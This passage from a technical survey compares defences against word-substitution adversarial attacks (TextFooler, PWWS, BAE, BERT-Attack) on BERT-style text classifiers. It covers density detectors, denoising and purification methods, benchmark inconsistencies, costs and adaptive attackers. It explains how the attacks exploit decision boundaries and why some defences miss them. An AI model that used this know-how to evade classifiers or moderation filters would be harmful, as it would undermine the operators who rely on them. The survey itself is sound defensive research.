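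With 768 numbers, the formula becomes unreliable. In some directions the training texts hardly vary at all, and the formula divides by these tiny variances. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a small error in the estimated average could in the worst case grow about a billionfold. A few outlying training texts can also distort the average and the covariance. Their detector, RDE (robust density estimation), deals with both problems:

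1. Run 8,000 training texts through the classifier and keep each one's vector from the last layer.
2. Apply kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation among the vectors, including curved ones. Keep the 100 strongest patterns and discard the rest.
3. For each label, fit a Gaussian to the reduced vectors of the training texts with that label. Use only the most tightly packed half or so of the points, so that outliers have no influence.
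4. For a new text, note the label that the classifier predicts, reduce the text's vector in the same way and compute its density under the Gaussian for that label.
5. Flag the text if the density is below a threshold.

In the fourth step, a negative review misclassified as positive is compared with real positive reviews. It may be very unusual among them even if it is quite ordinary for a negative review.

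Fitting the densities takes about 25 seconds and requires no adversarial examples, but the defender needs training texts and the classifier's internal vectors. The table shows what each part of the method adds at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the victim model.

| Share of TextFooler's examples caught (%) | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 48.7 | 75.7 | 31.7 |
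| FGWS | 84.6 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Gaussian on the full vectors | 86.3 | 77.8 | 33.3 |
| Gaussian after kernel PCA | 96.3 | 96.2 | 61.3 |
| RDE | 96.6 | 95.8 | 66.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from kernel PCA. Its ability to find curved patterns matters, since ordinary PCA, which finds only straight ones, reached 89.5% on IMDB. Ignoring outliers made little difference except on SST-2.

Across four datasets, four attacks and two classifiers, RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS scored 0.1 points higher. Two other combinations were missing because the stricter version of TextFooler produced too few examples on SST-2.

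These tests used only attacks that had changed the label. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attacks, RDE's AUC barely changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which usually succeed, but dropped sharply for BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler. Some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, so no detector could do well on them. Still, the result suggests that RDE responds mostly to the wrong label rather than the tampering. A company using RDE to discard every doctored review would keep many that had failed to fool the classifier.

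### Depth and nearest neighbours

Colombo and colleagues avoid the covariance matrix altogether. Their detector, LAROUSSE, uses a measure called halfspace-mass depth, which is high for a point deep inside a cloud and low for one at its edge. A program cuts the space in two at random, finds the share of training texts on the same side as the new text, and repeats this 10,000 times. As in RDE, only training texts with the predicted label count. The depth is the average share,

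*D*(*z*) = E[share of training texts on *z*'s side of the cut].

With three cuts, a central text might share its side with 70%, 60% and 55% of the training texts, which average to a depth of 62%. An outlying text might share its side with 90%, 8% and 2%, for a depth of 33%. The method doesn't assume that the training texts follow a Gaussian distribution. The score changes in jumps, when a text crosses a cut, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

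The tests covered nine attacks on three datasets. The detectors used either the last layer's vector or the logits, which are the classifier's raw scores for each label. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that a detector flags when it catches 90% of attacks.

| Average over all tests (%) | AUC, BERT | False positives, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | False positives, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
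| Perplexity | 76.1 | 58.4 | 77.7 | 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 88.8 | 49.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1 | 32.3 | 90.0 | 31.9 |
| Depth, last layer | 92.0 | 32.1 | 93.4 | 29.0 |
| Depth, logits | 91.9 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 32.1 |

Even the best detector flags about three clean texts in ten at this setting. Depth is better than the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis detector here seems to be the plain version, without kernel PCA or outlier removal. RDE improved on that version too, so the table doesn't show whether depth or RDE is better.

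Another approach looks only at a text's nearest neighbours. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, tried two versions, both of which need adversarial examples for training. The first measures the distance to the closest training text with the same predicted label, using embeddings from four language models. The second, taken from image research, is local intrinsic dimensionality. If *r*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest of *k* neighbours, then

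LID = −[(1/*k*) Σᵢ log(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ)]⁻¹.

A text with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, as they might be for a text outside the cloud, the LID is 12.5. The detector computes the LID at each of BERT's twelve layers.

On IMDB, the two detectors were 76% to 95% accurate, depending on the attack. On word swaps in MNLI sentence pairs, they reached only 63% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. LID averaged about 77%, compared with around 90% or more on images. Liu and colleagues point out that the MNLI test sentences came from different sources than the training sentences. Clean texts from a new source may already be far from their neighbours, which makes it hard for a distance detector to tell them from attacks.

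### Adversarial texts that stay close

Density should work well for detecting an adversarial text that is far from every group of natural texts. *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023) describes two harder cases, in which the text lies near the natural texts of the wrong class, or in a pocket among them, where its density looks normal.

In *CASN*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) mainly criticize density methods because they can miss adversarial examples that lie close to the manifold of natural text. They cite Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's account of image attacks, in which adversarial examples lie only a short distance from the manifold, in a direction perpendicular to it. For text, they report that RDE's AUC on AG News was 92.3% against TextFooler but only 67.0% against a stricter version of TextFooler, whose texts are closer to the originals.

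The evidence is weaker than it looks because this test included failed attacks, and the stricter TextFooler changes the label of only about one AG News text in twenty. Yoo and colleagues, who counted only successful attacks, report an AUC of 97.5% for the same attack. Colombo and colleagues also used only successful attacks and found the stricter attack easy to detect on SST-2. At a 90% detection rate, their detector wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean texts, compared with over 70% for one misspelling attack. The stricter attack is probably easy to detect because it permits few swaps, so it succeeds mainly on texts that were already near the decision boundary.

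CASN measures how far denoising moves a text's embedding, instead of measuring density. A network learns to remove noise from the embeddings of natural texts. The detector runs this network on each input for many small steps and adds up the cosine similarity between the starting embedding and the current one. A low total means the embedding moved far from where it started, which CASN treats as a sign of an attack.

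The reported AUC is at least 99.8% against TextFooler on all three datasets and 95.8% against the stricter version on AG News. These scores are surprisingly high for a test that includes failed attacks. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's many steps make it very slow and that it transfers poorly between kinds of text.

The drift doesn't usually return an attacked text's embedding to the region for its correct label. After 90 steps, BERT's accuracy on attacked texts rose from 12.8% to 24.5% on AG News and only from 4.8% to 8.0% on SST-2. Detection also depends on an extra training step that separates texts with different labels. Without it, AUC on AG News fell from 96.9% to 22.7%, so the detector generally rated clean texts as more suspicious than attacked ones. This dependence on labels suggests that drift measures more than how unnatural a text is.

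A detector can do without any model of natural text. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, compute how much a small shift in the input's embeddings can raise the classifier's loss:

*S*(*x*) = max L(*x*′, *ŷ*) over all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where *ŷ* is the predicted label and ε limits the size of the shift. Training pushes natural texts away from the decision boundary, while attacks stop just past it, so the same shift raises the loss far more for an adversarial text.

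| AUC against TextFooler (%), BERT | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.8 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| RDE | 92.8 | 94.5 | 80.1 |
| Sharpness | 96.0 | 98.8 | 92.8 |

On these texts, closeness to the boundary was a better signal than distance from the training data. Sharpness had an AUC of only 72.8% against the stricter TextFooler on AG News. But Zheng and colleagues report exactly the same RDE results for that attack as Bao and colleagues, so this test probably also included failed attacks.

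### How much distance adds to confidence

Low density and low confidence are hard to separate because the classifier computes its raw scores from the last layer's embedding. For example, an embedding halfway between the positive and negative reviews is far from both groups and also gets a confidence near 50%.

Colombo and colleagues' table suggests that distance and classifier confidence overlap a great deal as signals. Mahalanobis distance worked better on the logits than on the whole vector, even though a sentiment classifier has only two logits, and its confidence depends on the gap between them. In Yin and colleagues' tests, plain confidence (MSP) also did about as well as RDE on ordinary attacks.

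RDE also misses more adversarial texts when the attacker tries to make the classifier confident in a wrong label. To counter this, Yoo and colleagues took 80 adversarial examples they had already caught and adjusted the classifier to be less certain about them. This lowers the density of such texts by moving them towards the boundary and away from every class. The adjustment raised AUC against the stronger TextFooler attack on BERT from 94.7% to 95.6%.

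Chiang and Lee found that adversarial examples look ordinary until about the tenth of BERT's twelve layers and start to look odd only in the layers that matter most for the label. This also suggests that their wording is not far from natural text, since otherwise the difference would probably show in earlier layers.

Still, distance sometimes contains more information than confidence. RDE's AUC against the stricter TextFooler on IMDB was about 17 points above MSP's. The two tests used different clean texts, but the gap is probably too large to come from that alone. A direct test of how much the manifold adds would compare a simple detector trained on confidence alone with one trained on confidence plus distance.

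### Replacing the embedding

Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD), Nguyen and Luu's main contribution, uses the manifold to correct inputs. It resembles Defense-GAN, which replaced each image with the closest one a generator could make, but TMD works on embeddings.

The embeddings of natural texts form separate groups. An ordinary generator turns random numbers into embeddings by a continuous function, which can't turn one connected space into several disconnected pieces, so it also produces embeddings in the gaps between groups. TMD instead uses an InfoGAN, whose generator *G* receives random numbers *z* and a code *c* that selects a group. A second network, *Q*, is trained to recover the code from the embedding, which pushes *G* to produce a different group for each code. The groups don't have to match the labels. There are up to 50, 100 or 200 of them, and unnecessary codes drop out during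 training.

For each input, TMD takes five steps:

1. Compute the text's embedding *t*.
2. Use *Q* to choose the group *c* that *t* most likely belongs to.
3. Draw *k* random vectors *z* and generate an embedding from each.
4. Keep the generated embedding closest to *t*, which is *t̂* = *G*(*z\**, *c*), with *z\** = arg min ‖*G*(*z*, *c*) − *t*‖.
5. Classify *t̂* and discard *t*.

The attacks in the tests could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 30% in a news item.

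| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMDB** | | | | |
| BERT | 92.2 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| BERT with TMD | 92.2 | 38.7 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa | 93.2 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa with TMD | 93.3 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 51.6 |
| **AG News** | | | | |
| BERT | 94.4 | 39.2 | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| BERT with TMD | 94.3 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0 | 44.1 | 34.5 | 44.5 |
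| RoBERTa with TMD | 95.0 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, which is impressive given that the classifier never receives the real embedding. Processing 1,000 reviews took 56 seconds instead of 27. The weakest result was for the larger version of BERT on AG News, where accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 20.8% to 30.5% and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

The separate groups were essential. With a generator that lacked them, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, and RoBERTa's fell from 51.6% to 2.9%. Yet this generator's embeddings were only about 19% further from the real BERT embeddings, and clean accuracy was nearly the same. Presumably it could reproduce an adversarial embedding in the gap between two groups, while the InfoGAN's output had to fall within one of them.

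A closer match isn't always better, since a perfect copy of an adversarial embedding would get the same wrong label. Robustness fell slightly when Nguyen and Luu drew more candidate embeddings than the number that worked best. They suspect that a larger search finds unlikely embeddings that are closer to the input but off the true manifold.

Some of TMD's robustness may be a side effect of how it changes the classifier's confidence. If the generated embeddings lie well inside a group, the classifier will be confident about nearly all of them. Small changes to the text would then barely affect its confidence, which would hamper TextFooler's search, as MaskPure's winner-takes-all vote did. Attacking the classifier with and without TMD, while it returns only labels, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

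### Removing noise from hidden states

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes part of the attack's effect instead of generating a new embedding. It works on the hidden state, the set of vectors that BERT's last layer produces for the tokens of a text. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2026 survey lists only three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers, including *DiffuseDef*.

The first stage is adversarial training on shifted word embeddings, usually with a method called FreeLB++. The researchers then freeze the classifier and train one extra layer to recognise noise. They add a random amount to the hidden state *h* of a clean text,

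*h*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ · *h* + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*,

where *ε* is Gaussian noise and *ᾱ*ₜ shrinks as the step number *t* grows, so later steps are noisier. The layer has to predict *ε* from *h*ₜ and *t*.

For a new text, the defence works as follows:

1. Compute the hidden state once.
2. Make ten copies and add one step's worth of noise to each.
3. Run five denoising steps, in which the extra layer estimates the noise in each copy and subtracts part of it.
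4. Average the ten copies and classify the result.

The method removes more noise than it adds. The extra denoising is meant to treat the attacker's changes as if they were noise too.

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, undefended | 94.4 | 10.2 | 27.1 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ only | 95.0 | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| AG News, DiffuseDef | 94.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
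| IMDB, undefended | 93.3 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ only | 94.3 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| IMDB, DiffuseDef | 94.4 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| QNLI, undefended | 90.8 | 21.5 | 13.3 |
| QNLI, FreeLB++ only | 90.3 | 45.6 | 30.5 |
| QNLI, DiffuseDef | 90.3 | 66.7 | 64.4 |

(In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.)

Adversarial training matters least. Without it, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 80.3%, compared with 64.2% without averaging and 57.1% without denoising, which is barely more than FreeLB++ achieves alone. The low accuracy without denoising makes sense because random noise mostly cancels when ten copies are averaged, leaving the classifier with nearly the original hidden state. Denoising a single copy helps more than averaging without denoising, but the attacker can then succeed because of one unlucky draw.

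Denoising moves the hidden states of adversarial texts only a little closer to those of the originals. The average distance fell from 12.5 to 10.7, so about 85% of the displacement remained. Like mask-and-refill purification, the defence preserves the label without reversing the attack's changes.

DiffuseDef protects the classifier partly by making the most important words harder to find, because removing a single word tends to change the classifier's confidence less. The average number of TextFooler queries on AG News rose from 426 to 877. Li and colleagues also tested two attacks that use the classifier's gradients. Accuracy on IMDB was 50.3% under one and 28.2% under the other, compared with 82.1% under TextFooler. FreeLB++ alone did worse against the same two attacks, scoring 15.5% and 3.4%.

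DiffuseDef needs less computation than defences that run the whole classifier on every copy, because it repeats only the extra layer. It takes about 267 billion operations per text, compared with 459 billion for ten full passes and 46 billion for the undefended classifier. Using a single denoising step lowers the total to 96 billion.

### Errors on the manifold

The main objection to this family of defences is that classifiers also make mistakes on natural inputs. Nguyen and Luu acknowledge that Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial images on the manifold in 2018. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued a year later that such cases are generalisation errors on ordinary inputs the classifier has not learned to handle. A density detector has no basis for flagging these inputs, and projecting them onto the manifold would leave them unchanged.

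It is reasonable to treat the two problems separately. More data and better training should reduce errors on the manifold, while a defence such as TMD deals with those off it. An attacker who can use only natural text has fewer options, but an operator whose classifier still makes errors on the manifold remains exposed. BERT mislabels about 8% of clean IMDB reviews, and an attacker can look for a fluent rewording that triggers the same kinds of error.

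Bao and colleagues respond by measuring how far denoising moves a text instead of measuring its density. This might reveal a text that is only slightly off the manifold, but it can't detect one that is on the manifold.

It is unclear how often attacks succeed with text that lies on the manifold. With TMD in place, TextFooler still fools BERT on about 52% of the IMDB reviews that BERT would otherwise label correctly. Some of the altered reviews may be natural text that BERT misclassifies, and for others the generator may have chosen the wrong group. Some may not be errors, because the attack changed the sentiment for human readers too. Measuring how far these reviews are from the manifold, and asking people to label them, would help distinguish these three cases.

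## The families on the same benchmarks

Figures from different papers rarely come from the same test. Published accuracies for an undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler range from about 10% to 61%, because each study trains its own classifier or sets its own limits on the attacker. Defences can only be ranked within a study that ran them all on the same texts.

### Seven detectors on the same texts

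Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard and six other detectors on the adversarial examples that Yoo and colleagues released, with BERT as the victim model. The table shows their results on AG News. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected at a 10% false positive rate.

| AG News (%) | AUC, TextFooler | AUC, PWWS | AUC, BAE | Caught, TextFooler | Caught, PWWS | Caught, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
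| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| WDR | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| RDE | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| GradMask | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Gaussian on the full vectors | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 78.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| Perplexity | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 |
| FGWS | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 |

The top four methods by AUC keep the same order under all three attacks, except that RDE and GradMask tie under PWWS. Below them, perplexity ranks above FGWS under TextFooler but below it under BAE and PWWS. Perplexity's AUC drops 22 points from TextFooler to BAE, whose substitutes fit their context better.

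The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Against TextFooler, perplexity has a higher AUC than FGWS but detects fewer attacks at the 10% threshold. Against PWWS, FGWS detects slightly more attacks than RDE and GradMask, although its AUC is more than four points lower.

Across AG News, IMDB and Yelp, RTD-Guard had the best AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the stricter TextFooler on IMDB, where RDE reached 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%.

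Some of these leads are very small. The AG News test with TextFooler had 2,444 texts. If half were adversarial, RTD-Guard caught about 12 more attacks than WDR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

RDE also did worse in this study than in its own paper. On AG News under BAE, Yoo and colleagues report that it caught 96.6% of attacks, compared with 89.6% here. The FGWS results in the two papers are almost identical, so the texts were probably the same. On IMDB, the new AUCs for RDE are closest to those Yoo and colleagues give for a version without outlier removal, which Zhu and colleagues may have run. With the original figure for RDE, RTD-Guard's lead in AUC on AG News shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.9 under BAE but stays at about three points under PWWS.

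The comparison leaves out plain confidence (MSP), a serious omission because RTD-Guard's first query already returns it. Yin and colleagues measured an AUC of 97.5% for MSP on AG News under TextFooler, which would put it second in the table. Their result for RDE on the same task is within 0.1 points of Zhu and colleagues', so the two tests seem similar enough for a rough comparison.

Under BAE on AG News, Yin and colleagues found an AUC of 96.0% for MSP, while Chiang and Lee found 89%. RTD-Guard's extra model and second query may therefore add about two points or about nine, depending on which estimate is used. On IMDB under TextFooler they may add almost nothing, since Chiang and Lee found 98% for MSP and RTD-Guard reaches 98.3%.

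The results may not carry over to other classifiers either. Yin and colleagues also attacked a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on SST-2. Against TextFooler, RDE's F1 was 72.8% with BERT but 15.6% with the BiLSTM. At a 10% false positive rate, the lower score means RDE caught about 9% of attacks, which is no better than guessing. FGWS, which doesn't use the classifier's internal vectors, still had an F1 of 86.2% with the BiLSTM.

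### Conflicting results for RDE on Yelp

The three studies report conflicting results for RDE on Yelp. The table shows the share of TextFooler's examples detected at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the victim model in all three.

| Share of attacks caught on Yelp (%) | Yoo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 97.9 | 95.8 | 72.0 |
| FGWS | 84.6 | 84.7 | 67.1 |
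| Perplexity | 40.2 | 39.8 | 45.7 |

Several possible explanations can be ruled out or look unlikely:

- **Victim model.** All three studies took their BERT classifier from the TextAttack library.
- **Attack settings.** Yin and colleagues used TextAttack's default settings. On AG News, their attack left BERT with 17.7% accuracy after an average of 334 queries. Yoo and colleagues report 18% and 334 queries.
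- **Choice of clean texts.** Yoo and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them on IMDB, and RDE caught 96.6% of attacks with one and 96.8% with the other.
- **Sample size.** Yin and colleagues had 738 adversarial Yelp reviews, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The gap is 24.

The adversarial texts are a more likely cause of the gap. Zhu and colleagues reused Yoo and colleagues' examples, while Yin and colleagues generated their own. FGWS, which doesn't use the classifier's internal vectors, also did much worse on the new examples, so a problem with RDE alone can't explain the gap.

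Yin and colleagues' Yelp examples also include many confident errors, which is surprising because an attack that stops at the first change of label shouldn't usually produce so many. MSP's threshold on Yelp was above 90%, and it still missed 26% of the ordinary examples, so the classifier must have been more than 90% confident in those errors. On AG News, MSP missed only 5%.

The sentiment of some of these reviews had probably changed for human readers too, but the same should be true of Yoo and colleagues' examples.

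RDE's results may also depend heavily on which training texts each study fitted it to, because the internal vectors of the Yelp version of BERT are hard to model. A Gaussian fitted to the full vectors had an AUC of 66.5% for that model, compared with 96.3% for RoBERTa on the same dataset.

Running a single implementation of RDE on both sets of reviews would show whether the texts or the fit caused the gap. Until then, RDE's results on AG News are more reliable, since all three studies report a detection rate of about 96% against TextFooler.

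### Purifiers tested under different rules

Purifiers are harder to compare. The table compares TMD, which replaces a text's embedding, with the mask-and-refill system of Li, Song and Qiu. A separate language model scores how similar each altered text is to the original, with identical texts scoring 1, and the similarity limit is the lowest score allowed. The accuracies are for BERT, and each pair gives TextFooler first and BERT-Attack second.

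| | TMD | Mask and refill |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 and 48 |
| Similarity limit, AG News | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Similarity limit, IMDB | 0.84 | 0.7 |
| Most words changed, AG News | 30% | No limit given |
| Most words changed, IMDB | 10% | No limit given |
| AG News, undefended (%) | 27.9 and 39.0 | 19.4 and 14.1 |
| AG News, defended (%) | 50.0 and 55.2 | 34.9 and 22.5 |
| IMDB, undefended (%) | 2.3 and 1.0 | 2.8 and 3.2 |
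| IMDB, defended (%) | 44.2 and 33.7 | 51.0 and 44.5 |

TMD has the higher accuracy on AG News and mask-and-refill on IMDB, but neither result shows which defence is better. On AG News, Li, Song and Qiu tested mask-and-refill against a stronger attack, which could depart much further from the original text than the one Nguyen and Luu used to test TMD. BERT-Attack left the undefended classifier with 14.1% accuracy in the mask-and-refill test, compared with 39.0% in the TMD test.

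On IMDB, mask-and-refill did better than TMD even though its attacker had looser limits. However, Li, Song and Qiu also retrained their classifier, while TMD's gain comes from changing the embedding. The undefended accuracies don't help to separate these effects, because both attacks brought them close to zero.

The samples also differ. Nguyen and Luu drew 1,000 texts at random from each test set, while Li, Song and Qiu used the 1,000 texts from TextFooler's original experiments. Li, Song and Qiu's best-known result, 81.5% on IMDB, comes from a test with only 12 candidates per word, and Nguyen and Luu did not run that test on TMD.

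RanMASK's results show how much the rules can matter. On IMDB with RoBERTa under TextFooler, Li, Song and Qiu list RanMASK's accuracy as 23.7%, while *GenFighter* gives 45.3%. Both papers put RanMASK's clean accuracy at about 93%. The gap of almost 22 points under attack is larger than any difference between TMD and mask-and-refill, except under BERT-Attack on AG News.

No study seems to have tested TMD and mask-and-refill under the same rules. Nguyen and Luu compared TMD with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms in many copies of a text and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. TMD had the higher accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. However, SAFER is a poor substitute for mask-and-refill because it doesn't use a language model to choose words that fit the context.

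*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tests a closer relative, RanMASK, which masks words without refilling them. Under the MAYA attack on AG News, accuracy was 28.0% with TMD, 19.8% with RanMASK and 17.0% with SAFER. RanMASK did better than TMD under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its swaps, scoring 85.3% and 84.1% in two tests where TMD scored 44.2% and 63.3%. RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than the other defences, and lowering its masking rate to recover that accuracy halved its accuracy under attack.

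### Access and running costs

An operator may have little choice between the families, because many of the methods need access that a company's interface doesn't provide. In the table, *n* is the number of words in the text, and the count of classifier runs includes the ordinary run.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Data needed beforehand | Classifier runs per text | Effect on clean texts | Output |
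|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | Clean texts | 1 | False alarms | Alarm |
| MSP | Confidence | Clean texts | 1 | False alarms | Alarm |
| RTD-Guard | Confidence | Clean texts | 2 | False alarms | Alarm |
| RDE | Internal vectors | Training texts | 1 | False alarms | Alarm |
| WDR | Raw scores | Clean and adversarial texts | *n* + 1 | False alarms | Alarm |
| MLMD | Labels | Clean and adversarial texts | 3*n* + 1 | False alarms | Alarm |
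| ADDMU | Confidence and dropout | Clean texts, some adversarial | Over 100 | False alarms | Alarm |
| Mask and refill, full system | Retrains it | Training texts | 10 | Accuracy down 1.1 to 1.4 points | Label |
| MaskPure | Confidence | Training texts | 11 | Accuracy within 0.5 points on AG News | Label |
| Three GPT-4o rewrites | Labels | None | 3 | Accuracy up 0.4 to down 2.2 points | Label |
| TMD | Replaces the embedding | Training texts | 1 | Accuracy down 0 to 0.1 points with BERT | Label |

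Zhu and colleagues also timed the detectors on the 2,444 AG News texts, using a single graphics card. The last column shows each time divided by the 8.9 seconds BERT took to classify the texts once.

| Method | Seconds | Equivalent BERT runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 8.9 | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 | 4 |
| Gaussian on the full vectors | 40.6 | 5 |
| RDE | 63.9 | 7 |
| FGWS | 78.3 | 9 |
| Perplexity | 123.1 | 14 |
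| GradMask | 168.3 | 19 |
| WDR | 384.1 | 43 |

RTD-Guard was the fastest detector, at about 14 milliseconds per text. It takes four times as long as BERT, although Zhu and colleagues call its running time only marginally higher. ELECTRA, the model that detects replaced words, accounts for about half of RTD-Guard's time. Using the smallest version of ELECTRA lowers the total running time only to 28.8 seconds.

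WDR takes as long as expected for about 40 extra classifications per news item, and its speed disadvantage would grow on IMDB, where the reviews are longer.

GradMask's time is harder to explain because two runs and a gradient calculation shouldn't take as long as 19 runs. Its implementation was probably inefficient. RDE's time may include fitting the densities, which happens only once.

MSP would take 8.9 seconds on this scale, since it adds no time to the classifier's ordinary run. ADDMU would need at least 890 seconds for its masked copies alone. Mask-and-refill with ten copies would take about 180 seconds if the model that fills in the words were as fast as the classifier.

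### How many alarms are correct

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, RTD-Guard, which detects 97.5% of adversarial inputs on AG News, would raise about 97 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

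Raising the detection rate would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. That share would be 8.9% for WDR and only 9.2% for a detector that caught every attack at the same false positive rate. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half of its alarms to be correct, RTD-Guard would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean texts while still catching 97.5% of attacks, or attacks would have to make up about 9% of all inputs.

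An operator could raise the threshold and accept more missed attacks. A detector that caught 80% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean texts would raise 179 alarms in 10,000 inputs, and 45% of those alarms would be correct. The usual measure fixes the false positive rate at 10%, so it doesn't show which of these detectors could catch 80% of attacks at a 1% rate.

Yoo and colleagues' data show the same effect. The stricter TextFooler rarely succeeds, so when they kept its natural success rate on IMDB, they had only about one adversarial text for every nine clean ones. RDE still caught 98.8% of attacks and its AUC hardly changed, but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. On AG News, where even fewer attacks succeeded, F1 fell to 47.4%, which means only about 31% of the texts it flagged were adversarial.

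### Purifying everything or only what looks suspicious

In the example above, the operator would have to discard or check about 1,090 of every 10,000 texts. If that is impractical, purification is the more natural choice, as long as it does little harm to clean texts.

Suppose all 100 attacks fool the undefended classifier and a purifier restores the correct label for 60 of them. If it lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points, as mask-and-refill did on AG News, it adds about 139 errors on the 9,900 clean texts, so the system makes more mistakes with the defence than without it. A defence that corrects the same 60 but lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points, as TMD did, would add only about 10 errors.

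In general, if the purifier restores a share *r* of attacked texts, purifying everything reduces the total number of errors only if the loss of clean accuracy is less than

π*r* / (1 − π).

With the numbers above, the limit is about 0.6 points. It would be higher if attacks were more common, or if an error caused by an attacker did more harm than an ordinary one. For example, a moderation service might accept several extra mistakes on harmless comments to stop one dangerous post.

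A detector can reduce the errors that purification adds on clean texts by selecting which texts to purify. Zhang and colleagues list this as an advantage of detection. If RTD-Guard screened texts for the purifier that loses 1.4 points, the only clean texts purified would be the 990 it flagged. The purifier would then add about 14 errors instead of 139, and would still correct about 58 attacks.

This estimate assumes that purification damages flagged and unflagged clean texts equally often. It probably damages flagged texts more often, because texts near the decision boundary are more likely both to be flagged and to change label when rewritten. In the worst case, all 139 errors would be among the flagged texts, and the detector would save computation but prevent none of them.

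RTD-Guard could both detect attacks and recover the correct label without another model, if the operator returned the masked text's label whenever it raised an alarm. In all three examples Zhu and colleagues print, the classifier labels the masked text correctly with at least 96% confidence. They don't report how often this works across the whole test set.

*GenFighter* combines the two approaches more closely:

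1. A language model paraphrases the input several times.
2. A density model, fitted to the classifier's internal vectors for its training texts, scores the original and the paraphrases.
3. The system keeps the texts that look most like the training data. If they still look unusual, it paraphrases them again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The classifier labels the remaining texts, and the system averages the results, giving more weight to texts with higher scores.

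*GenFighter* paraphrases every input at least once, but clean accuracy on AG News with BERT fell by only 0.2 points. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 46.7% to 77.5%, compared with 62.2% for RanMASK in the same test. But RanMASK did better on IMDB under BERT-Attack, with 51.5% against *GenFighter*'s 44.0%.

Part of the improvement comes from also training the classifier on paraphrases. With RoBERTa on AG News, this step alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.6% to 59.7%, and the full system reached 79.7%. The experiment didn't test paraphrasing inputs without the density scores, so it doesn't show how much the detector contributes to the remaining 20 points.

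## Attackers who know the defence

A static attack tests a defence on texts that the attacker wrote to fool a different system. A spammer can often find out which messages get past a filter, and will keep trying until one does. The filter's operator therefore needs to know how well the classifier and its defence withstand attacks aimed at both together, and several of the gains reported so far lack this measurement.

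### What each study attacked

| Defence | What the attacker targeted |
|---|---|
| MLMD | The bare classifier |
| Rewriting with GPT-3.5 | The bare classifier |
| Three rewrites with GPT-4o | The bare classifier |
| FGWS | Both, in separate tests |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | Both, in separate tests |
| ATINTER | The defended system |
| Mask and refill | The defended system |
| MaskPure | The defended system |
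| TMD | The defended system, judging by the results |
| DiffuseDef | The defended system |

Zhang et al. and Moraffah et al. generated their adversarial texts before applying the defence. Li, Song and Qiu attacked the defended system. Gietz and Kalita did too, generating new texts for each version of MaskPure. They call this "transfer" evaluation, which is confusing because a transfer attack normally reuses texts made against another model.

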